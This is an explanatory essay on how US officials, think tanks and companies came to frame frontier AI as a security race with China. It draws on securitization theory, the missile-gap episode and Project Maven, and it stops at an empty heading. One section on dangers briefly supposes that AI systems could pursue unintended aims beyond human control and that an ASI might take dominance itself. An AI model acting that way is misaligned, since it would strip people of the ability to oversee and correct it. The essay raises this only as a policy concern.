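# How frontier AI came to be treated as a matter of national security competition

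## What is being claimed when AI is called a national security competition

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of US national security policy between about 2014 and 2026. Defense officials first treated it as a question of weapons and military software. Over the following decade, a congressional commission, think tanks, company executives and presidents of both parties widened the subject to the whole technology, and many of them came to describe its development as a contest with China that one side will win. This race framing was ordinary official language by 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

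People who call AI a national security competition may mean that armed forces need AI, that leadership in AI decides national power, that the United States and China are in an arms race, or that AI is itself a danger. These claims need different evidence and often support different policies.

### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text, code and images so that they can write, program, analyze data and operate other software. The same model can draft a contract or search a bank's systems for weaknesses, which is why security officials take an interest in a commercial product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead the field, followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. According to *The Myth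 of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the gap was already marginal for many everyday uses in January 2026.

The US government also has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model." Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, to decide which models qualify based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

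Two further terms refer to systems beyond today's frontier. Rendall and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI far more capable than that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so "SI" in later federal documents means ordinary AI, not ASI.

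Compute is the computing power needed to train AI models and to run them each time someone uses them. Developers do both on specialized chips, chiefly Nvidia's, in large data centers. For at least a decade, they have improved models largely by training them on more data with more compute. *The Myth of the AI Race* estimates that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent, and it ranks compute above the models themselves as the main American advantage.

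Chips also attract policymakers because they are physical objects that very few firms can make in advanced form, so governments can count them and license or block their sale. Ideas and code, by contrast, cross borders in seconds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and finds proposals to control chips much as governments control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb. The usual tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. These controls leave a gap, since a Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may be able to rent time on one in a third country.

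### Who makes the policy

The rule that addressed this gap shows how the main US bodies work together. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued limits on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy, had written and directed the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license for chips bound for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes its chair, John Moolenaar,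 praising the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race".

Congress passes laws, sets budgets and holds hearings. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties backed keeping the American lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). Congress also creates commissions, which investigate and make nonbinding recommendations. The two relevant here are the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2021, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports every year.

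The White House acts largely through executive orders. These bind federal agencies immediately, but the next president can cancel them. President Joe Biden's main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. The Pentagon, which Trump's orders now call the Department of War, buys and uses AI and includes the NSA. The Commerce Department handles export controls and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, technical standards.

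Think tanks have no formal power, but they supply papers, witnesses and staff, and people move between them and government. For example, R. David Edelman, a guest on the Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat before he became a Brookings fellow.

### The military claim: armed forces need AI

The claim that AI gives a military advantage is the most modest of the four. It holds if AI makes a force so much better at finding targets, moving supplies, defending networks or steering drones that a force without it would be at a serious disadvantage. It does not depend on who trained the best model or on China being ahead, since an army might need AI against any opponent. The claim supports military budgets, faster purchasing and staff training. It also supports careful testing, because a system that fails in combat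 gives no advantage. In June 2026 Trump issued a memo along these lines, which called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

Officials have made the military claim while doubting that a race was under way. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called for more investment in AI but said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". The remark appears in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

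### The leadership claim: AI decides national power

This version of the claim is economic. In a January 2025 order, Trump made it official policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity and security (Federal Register, 2025). The claim is true if AI spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, if leading countries gain much more than those that follow, and if the gap lasts long enough to turn into military and diplomatic strength.

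The usual precedent is the industrial revolution, for which CNAS gives figures. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. In 1790 Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China roughly a third; by 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface. These figures are good evidence that lagging far behind in a general technology can be ruinous, but weaker evidence for a contest with one winner. This is because several European countries gained together, and they differed from Russia in using machines across the economy, regardless of who had invented them.

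Two objections go further. An essay on the legal and security site Lawfare points out that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and expects digital capabilities to spread between countries even faster than weapons did. *The Myth of the AI Race* divides the competition into fields including advanced models, compute, global influence over standards, and AI in robots and factories, and predicts that each country may lead in some.

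The leadership claim supports research funding, data centers, energy supply and rapid adoption, but on chips it has been used to justify opposite policies. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to a summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Moolenaar used nearly the same words to justify keeping chips from China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they bring American firms revenue and tie foreign users to American technology, while opponents argue that compute is what China lacks most. Both sides say they want to win the race, but they disagree about which effect is larger.

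### The arms-race claim: the United States and China are racing

In the study of war, an arms race usually means that rival states build up weapons quickly, each because the other is doing so. For the AI competition to be one, both governments would have to be pursuing the same capability, and each would have to be speeding up in response to the other. CNAS argues that the competition does not meet this definition, partly because AI is a general technology and no more a weapon than the combustion engine is. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, though they allow that it could include one in military uses of AI.

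A stronger version of the claim gives the race the finish line that the Lawfare essay argues it lacks. If AI systems could do AI research, each generation might quickly build a better one in an "intelligence explosion", and the first country to reach AGI might reach ASI before anyone could catch up. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. This version holds only if the explosion is fast, secrets don't leak, the leader can turn its lead into dominance before rivals react, and China is also racing to AGI.

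The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States, but it also cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. Both steps show that the state regards AI as strategic, but neither proves that it is sprinting to AGI. Public restraint is also weak evidence that there are no secret plans. A government that expects its rival to race has a reason to start racing too, so the claim that there is a race could become true because people acted on it.

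People who accept that AI is a national security competition usually favor a large state program, secrecy, denying chips to rivals and light regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. The same premise supports arms control equally well. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of a "global AI arms race" because they wanted to prevent one in autonomous weapons.

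### The danger claim: AI itself threatens the nation or humanity

This claim is about the technology, regardless of who builds it, and covers two dangers. One is misuse, in which a criminal, terrorist or hostile state uses a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. This danger is real to the extent that models substantially help such people and defenses do not improve as quickly. The other is loss of control, in which systems more capable than people pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. This would require such systems to arrive before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to place itself above all others, and that an ASI outside human control might take that position itself.

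Misuse and loss of control are both reasons for testing before release, reporting of incidents and research on safeguards, but they have different implications for rivalry. Fear of misuse can justify secrecy and export controls, since fewer people with access means fewer who can abuse the technology, so it is compatible with competition with China. Fear of loss of control is an argument against haste, because winning a race does not protect the winner from a system it cannot control. It also gives rivals a shared interest in preventing that outcome. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for reporting incidents, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

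Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, a colonel who runs an army depot might want software that predicts when truck parts will fail, because convoys keep breaking down. She accepts the military claim but thinks talk of an arms race is nonsense, since her trucks break down whatever the Chinese army buys. Her brother, a virologist, worries that a chatbot will help somebody make a pathogen. He wants every new model tested before release, whether it comes from California or Hangzhou, and he has no opinion on the military's use of AI.

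Published positions are just as mixed. Pascal and Hwang (2019) accepted that China's strength in AI should cause serious concern but called the arms-race framing "wrong and counterproductive". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* pairs intense competition with narrow cooperation on safety, such as sharing information on incidents. In *Why Is AI a National Security Imperative?*, written for the American Security Project, a think tank, Manning (2025) took the arms race as given and warned that the United States could lose its dominance through its own regulation.

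### Turning points, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launches the Defense Innovation Initiative to renew the US military's technological edge. |
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers publish their open letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons. |
| July 2017 | China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. |
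| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, issues its final report. |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| November 2024 | The US-China commission recommends a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI. |
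| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and makes "global AI dominance" official policy. |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes an action plan for winning the AI race. |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 chip sales to China and signs an order against differing state AI laws. |
| June 2026 | Trump creates the "covered frontier model" category, with voluntary government access before release. |
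| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue and an incident channel; Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips. |

Two theories of politics could help explain this sequence. Securitization theory describes how an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, whether or not the threat is real. Applying it to AI means examining who presented AI as such a threat, on whose behalf, which audience accepted the claim and what that acceptance permitted. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes that narrative largely to securitization. The advocacy coalition framework follows people in different organizations who share basic beliefs and coordinate for years to turn them into policy. It is better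 suited to explaining why parts of the competitive view outlasted changes of president. Each theory yields predictions about safety rules, dealings with China and whose views are considered, which can be tested against the record since 2014.

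## How an issue comes to be treated as a security threat

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, developed securitization theory in Copenhagen from the late 1980s. He set it out in a 1998 book with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, and other scholars call this group the Copenhagen School.

Securitization theory grew out of a dispute over what "security" should cover. Cold War specialists had mostly studied armies and weapons, and in the 1980s critics wanted to add pollution, poverty and migration. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that both camps treated security as an objective condition and assumed that more of it was always better. He saw it as one of several ways to handle an issue. Because the word is historically associated with defense and the state, calling pollution a security problem implies that there is an enemy and that the state should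 repel it. Wæver thought this was "not always an improvement".

### Security as something people do with words

Philosophers use the term "speech act" for a statement that performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver counted "security" among these acts. By calling a development a security problem, officials claim a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

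He had communist Eastern Europe in mind. Governments there tied public order to the survival of the regime, so a demand for freer contact with the West could bring a police response. Reformers and Western diplomats had to press for change without giving the rulers a pretext to invoke security.

The claim has this force because a state that loses its independence can no longer decide anything else, so a threat to independence comes before schools, taxes and ordinary law. Wæver took this pattern from war, in which each side commits everything to one contest because the result will settle all other questions. He argued that the pattern can also appear in contests without fighting. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" describes AI as such a contest.

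### The five parts

The securitizing actor is the person or body that presents an issue as a threat. Wæver's early work gave this role to state elites, and a defense secretary does start with more credibility than a campaigner. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, reserves the term for people who can act on the threat themselves or order others to act, and calls everyone else's appeals "securitizing requests". By her definition, a president can securitize AI, but a think tank or a company's chief executive can only make securitizing requests.

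The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger, usually the state. Later writers allow others, up to humanity as a whole, and call securitization on that scale macrosecuritization. The choice of referent object affects who can be the enemy. China can be the source of a danger to the United States, but when humanity is in danger, the Chinese are among the people to protect.

An existential threat is one that could destroy the referent object (the thing to be protected) or, for a state, its power to govern itself. Wæver noted that security problems have traditionally involved a hostile will, with one government trying to impose itself on another. Pollution fits this pattern badly because nobody intends it. An AI accident is hard to present to officials as a security threat for the same reason, whereas a threat from a rival government involves an enemy.

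In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security issue only when the audience for the claim accepts it as one. There may be several audiences, and they may disagree. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, takes an example from Paul Roe, who separates moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003 Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public that Britain should invade Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

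Exceptional measures are actions that the audience would not otherwise allow, such as secrecy, bans or detention without trial. The security claim doesn't determine which rule must be broken. *Securitisation, terror, and control* (2012) examines this problem using Britain's control orders, which let the government restrict the movements of terrorism suspects whom no court had convicted. Ministers could have responded to the same threat by breaking other rules. A government could likewise cite the fear of losing to China to justify a secret state laboratory, a ban on chip sales or the repeal of a safety rule, and the theory alone doesn't predict which it will choose.

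### Moves, successes and the way back

A speech that presents something as an existential threat is a securitizing move. It fails if listeners dismiss the claim, or if they agree there is a danger but think ordinary rules can handle it.

The 1998 book gives conflicting answers on whether the audience's acceptance is enough for securitization to succeed. One passage lists emergency action and the breaking of rules among the components of securitization. Another, a page earlier, requires only that the speaker make the case for the threat well enough to legitimize such steps: "we do not push the demand so high". Floyd reconciles the passages by reading them as two stages. The issue is securitized when the audience accepts the threat, and the securitization succeeds once extraordinary measures follow. On this reading, if Congress accepted that AI rivalry endangers the nation but passed nothing,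 the issue would be securitized, but the securitization would not yet have succeeded.

Desecuritization is the reverse process, returning an issue to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it. Wæver's slogan for it was "less security, more politics". His main example is West German policy under Willy Brandt, chancellor from 1969 to 1974, who sought to stabilize relations with the communist states in order to change them. Eastern governments that felt less threatened had fewer excuses to treat contact with the West as dangerous. Wæver credits this policy with softening those governments, though not with bringing them down. He describes their fall in 1989 as a failed speech act, in which nobody in the ruling circles would call their countries to order when the moment came.

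Wæver preferred desecuritization. A contributor to the *Securitization Forum*, a series on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, says the original theory came with "pre-installed politics", a recommendation to handle the environment as the environment and religion as religion. Scholars who say that an issue has been securitized are therefore often also criticizing the fact that it was. They need a separate argument for that criticism, because some dangers, such as an invasion, do call for extraordinary measures.

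### What the critics dispute

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argues that the words matter less than the Copenhagen authors supposed, and that the outcome depends mostly on context and audience. In his account, speakers use images, analogies and emotions, and listeners respond based on what they already know and fear. The Copenhagen authors can reply that they always listed context as a "facilitating condition", and Wæver grants that an argument can be powerful in one period and absurd in another.

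That concession creates a contradiction, however, because uttering "security" cannot change the situation by itself if the audience must also agree. Stritzel (2007) finds several internal tensions of this kind in the theory. The version that requires the audience's agreement is better for studying actual events, because evidence can contradict it. A researcher can look for the votes, budgets and polls that should exist if people accepted the claim.

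Didier Bigo, a French scholar whose followers are often called the Paris School, studies professional routine rather than speeches. In his view, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts make security through their daily work, including databases, watch lists and risk profiles. These professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, though no single speech had persuaded the public that asylum seekers resemble terrorists. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites a study by Tugba Basaran which found that ordinary legislation had created the waiting zones where airports hold arriving foreigners.

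Wæver asks how researchers who do this kind of work can know that a given routine is a security practice at all, if a dramatic claim no longer marks out security. The question is fair, but both accounts can be true of the same history. A dramatic claim may persuade a legislature to create a licensing office, and the office's staff may keep adding to their lists for years after the speeches have stopped.

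Critics also ask how anyone could measure "exceptional". Michael C. Williams asks whether small regulatory changes count if officials describe them in the language of security. Floyd observes that democratic governments rarely suspend the law and instead pass new laws, grant emergency powers, or assign existing security agencies to matters they had not handled before. She counts all three as exceptional.

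She then drops the requirement. In her revised theory, a securitization has succeeded when an actor identifies a threat, that actor or a subordinate changes behavior, and the actor justifies the change by the threat. This test is easy to apply but very broad. A routine software purchase would pass if the official who ordered it named China as the reason. Using both of her ideas is more informative, the test to establish that a security claim changed policy and the list of exceptional steps to judge how large the change was.

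A contributor to Duck of Minerva also questions the theory's ability to predict, complaining that securitization "describes a process" without a full causal theory behind it. Researchers have mostly studied successful cases, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* points out, so they know much less about why attempts to securitize an issue fail.

### Threat logic and risk logic

People sometimes speak of security without naming an enemy. Olaf Corry (2012) described a different pattern, "riskification", in which officials point to conditions that might lead to harm and set up lasting programs to make society less vulnerable. Thomas Diez and his co-authors used a similar distinction in their work on climate change, where there is often no clear adversary. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a comparison by Mark Rhinard and colleagues of the two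 patterns with ordinary politics. The first three rows below follow that comparison, and the last applies it to AI.

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | A direct danger to the survival of something they value | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What they propose | Defend against the danger | Govern better and build resilience | Weigh the problem against other goods |
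| What this justifies | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |
| An example from AI | Deny a rival advanced chips | Test models for help with pathogens before release | Decide who pays for a data center's power lines |

Risk logic can reach further into everyday life than threat logic, though it sounds milder. Programs against a risk have no natural end because a risk never quite disappears, while an enemy can be defeated or make peace. Corry associated risk logic with long-term social engineering.

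The line between security politics and ordinary politics is also blurred. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order resemble those that drug and aircraft makers already face, so a government could impose them without any talk of security. They think a government would probably have to present AI as a security threat before it could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability.

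Floyd rejects the distinction between security and risk. She argues that the analyst decides arbitrarily whether officials are "doing" security or "doing" risk, while the officials may regard all of it as security policy. Her objection is stronger against sorting people or agencies into two kinds than against sorting arguments, because a reader can tell where each logic begins even when a speaker names an adversary in one sentence and recommends routine testing in the next.

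### A worked example: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than America. It makes a good test of the theory because later evidence settled the facts.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Earlier that year President Dwight Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found the RAND Corporation, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The committee broadened its study to cover nuclear defense as a whole. Its secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, reached Eisenhower in November and warned that American bombers might be almost defenseless against a missile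 attack by 1959. The committee recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, much of it for fallout shelters, when the annual defense budget was around $40 billion.

The committee made a securitizing move with a very small audience. It presented Soviet missiles as a threat to the nation's survival, and it had to persuade Eisenhower. He mostly refused. He accepted some measures to speed up missile programs and protect the bombers, but he turned down the shelters and worried that spending on such a scale would strain the economy and make the country a garrison state.

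Newspapers reported the committee's conclusions in December 1957, and American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of the missiles by the early 1960s. Stuart Symington, a senator and former Air Force secretary, and the columnist Joseph Alsop accused the administration of letting the country fall behind. Senator John F. Kennedy repeated the charge in a Senate speech in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it, because U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of a large missile force. For most of those years, he could not mention the photographs without exposing the flights.

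Balzacq emphasizes context, and in this case Americans had watched Sputnik cross the sky and had already lived through a scare about a "bomber gap". The Paris School would look at the intelligence offices, where analysts could not count existing Soviet missiles and so estimated how many Soviet factories could build. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced the highest figures.

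Within weeks of Kennedy taking office in January 1961, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House played the remark down. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and more capacity to build the land-based Minuteman missile, and said that the country had not led the world in missile strength. In September an intelligence estimate that drew on the first satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, with several dozen intercontinental missiles, a small fleet of missile submarines and far more bombers. The American build-up continued anyway, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000 missiles.

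Whether this was a successful securitization depends on the test. Kennedy won a very close election fought over many issues, so his victory is weak evidence that voters accepted the claim. The money that Congress approved is stronger evidence, but it went through the normal budget process and broke no rules. The securitization was incomplete by the strict standard of the 1998 book, but it succeeded by Floyd's, since Kennedy named a threat, acted and gave the threat as his reason.

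The theory explains well how a warning that failed with a president could succeed with the press and Congress. It also draws attention to weapons programs that continued after their justification was gone. It cannot show whether the warning was true, which was settled by satellite cameras. Symington and Kennedy would have given the same speeches if the Soviet Union had been building 500 missiles, and a student of securitization would have described them in the same way. The people who raised the alarm in 1957 had reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had tested its missile first and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production. The theory also gives no way to tell whether Symington was frightened, loyal to the Air Force or running for president.

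### Three predictions for AI

These predictions are inferences from Copenhagen School writings that do not discuss frontier AI. Each assumes that the president and Congress have accepted the threat-logic claim that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead of China.

1. **Safety regulation.** Rules that slow American developers will lose ground, because any delay now looks like help to the enemy. Officials will repeal such rules, make them voluntary or keep the ones that also guard against China, such as protecting models from theft. State power over AI need not shrink overall, since the same logic favors secrecy and export controls. It would count against the prediction if Washington imposed binding tests or licenses on American companies, for the sake of preventing accidents or protecting consumers, while still describing a race. The prediction would also lose much of its interest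 if similar rules failed just as often in areas without a foreign rival, such as online privacy. Business lobbying or a general dislike of regulation would then explain the outcome equally well.

2. **International coordination.** The United States will cooperate mainly with allies, and largely on denying technology to China. Agreements with China will be few and narrow, and they will follow a softening of language, as Brandt's diplomacy would suggest. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests fits that timing, since Kennedy had asked Americans two months earlier to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union. Binding limits on AI development, agreed while Washington still named China as the enemy, would count against the prediction. There is a plausible route to them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government worried about AI-assisted biological weapons may adopt safeguards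 for its own protection that also protect other countries, and that such steps can lead to joint action. The outcome may therefore depend on whether officials fear China or the technology more.

3. **Voice.** Security officials, the military and the companies whose chips and models count as national assets will gain access to decisions. Labor unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates will lose it, or will have to restate their concerns as ways of beating China. This follows from Wæver's view that elites speak security from within institutions. It also follows from work by Lene Hansen, another Copenhagen scholar, on people who cannot safely voice their insecurity at all. Lists of congressional witnesses, advisory board members and White House guests offer a check. The prediction fails if the mix of people on them stayed the same or broadened as the race claim spread. If the large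 AI companies already dominated those lists before anyone spoke of a race, the framing did not put them there.

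## Pentagon officials, think tanks and a congressional commission, 2014 to 2021

The first people to tie AI to rivalry with China worked in the Pentagon. Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, in mid-2014, after about a year running the think tank CNAS. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan seemed to be winding down. Defense planners believed that China and Russia had meanwhile built long-range missiles and air defenses that could keep American forces out of a war in Asia or Europe. Work wanted to treat both countries as strategic competitors. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), describes that idea as still "somewhat heretical" in the Pentagon of 2014.

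### Robert Work and the Third Offset

An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantages, so that a country does not have to match every tank and plane. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet armies. From the 1970s it relied on guided munitions, stealth aircraft and better sensors. Deputy Secretary Work proposed a third offset, and in a Brussels speech in April 2016, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said its "technological sauce" would be AI and autonomy.

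Work explained the idea through Britain's air defense in 1940. Radar and lookouts found the German bombers, underground command posts decided where to send fighters, and the fighters and guns attacked. He called such an arrangement a battle network and expected AI to speed up every part of it, while people kept the decision to use lethal force. "You are in a competition, whether you know it or not," he said. He urged speed because AI, unlike the decisive technologies of the Cold War, was coming from companies that sold worldwide rather than from governments, so any rival could quickly copy an American advance.

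Work made a fairly restrained version of the military claim. He named Russia and China as the rivals, linking AI to particular competitors, which earlier Pentagon research on autonomous machines had mostly not done. But he described the purpose as preventing a war between great powers, insisted that nobody was planning one, and did not say that the nation's survival depended on AI.

Work promoted the link through two internal groups, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and the informal "Breakfast Club". Greg Grant, who directed the panel and advised Work on the strategy, later became a fellow at CNAS, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). Gentile et al. found that Work's team deliberately used the story of the first two offsets to win over colleagues. The story was weaker than it sounded because the Soviet bloc never invaded Western Europe, so nobody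 knows whether those offsets would have worked in battle.

The campaign succeeded inside the department. Trump's 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its main ideas, including competition with China and Russia, even though Work had left office and the presidency had changed parties. Gentile and colleagues think the Third Offset probably contributed a good deal to the change in thinking but was not its direct cause, and that it is too early to judge whether it has offset any Chinese or Russian weapon.

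### Project Maven and the Google protest

In April 2017 Work founded Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven team was to label images, train software to recognize objects in them and fit the software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. According to a Department of Defense announcement that summer, the project began with 38 classes of objects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that a team of six had started the work and that intelligence analysts were soon using the results against the Islamic State (ISIS).

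Work justified Maven by the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but its first target was a terrorist group with no comparable technology. Maven passes Floyd's broad test of successful securitization because Work cited the threat as his reason for the change. However, it broke no rules, and the Pentagon could have bought the same software to save analysts' time.

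Google signed a contract to supply some of the software in September 2017. Many of its employees objected when they found out. In a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, they argued that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 3,100 people had signed it when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that the number reached about 4,000, a dozen employees resigned, and over 1,000 academics signed their own petition. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out work on weapons but allowed other work with the military.

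In securitization theory, the audience is usually a parliament or an electorate. Work's argument implied another audience, because if the important technology comes from companies, the Pentagon needs the consent of the people who build it. In 2018 those people refused, and Work publicly criticized Google for it. He pointed out that the company had just opened an AI laboratory in Beijing, whose research he expected to reach the Chinese military.

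Google later reversed its refusal. It removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Management went ahead despite a letter of protest signed by around a thousand employees. A former employee who had resigned over Maven attributed the different outcome to layoffs and to Google closing the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. Her explanation is about employees' bargaining power, so the reversal is weak evidence that Google's engineers came to believe in the race.

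### Two Sputnik moments

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that rewards long-range strategy. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that the match led to high-level Chinese military seminars, and that some Chinese strategists saw it as proof that a machine could plan at the level war requires. AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Two months later China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who had run Google's business in China, later called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment".

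Eric Schmidt made the same comparison for the United States at a CNAS conference in November 2017. He was then chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Summarizing China's plan, he said the country meant to catch up by 2020, that by 2025 "they will be better than us", and that by 2030 it would dominate the AI industries. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he recalls how Sputnik led to NASA and tells the audience that "this is that moment". He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians.

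Schmidt put the plan's goals more strongly than the plan did. The Chinese government aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. When an audience member asked for his own forecast, Schmidt said he expected the American lead to last another five years, after which China might draw level. Defense One, a defense news site, ran the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), which presented a Chinese goal as Schmidt's prediction. That prediction proved too early, although the American lead had narrowed a good deal by 2026. According to the same article, Schmidt disliked the term "arms race" because AI is much more than a weapon.

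Schmidt moved the subject from the military claim to the leadership claim, speaking of companies, universities and immigration rather than the missiles and battle networks that had worried Robert Work. As an adviser he could only make what Floyd calls a securitizing request, but he had a credibility that Pentagon officials lacked, because he had run one of the companies building the technology. Gregory Allen, a fellow at CNAS, called the speech a "wake-up call" in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat*.

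### The first studies

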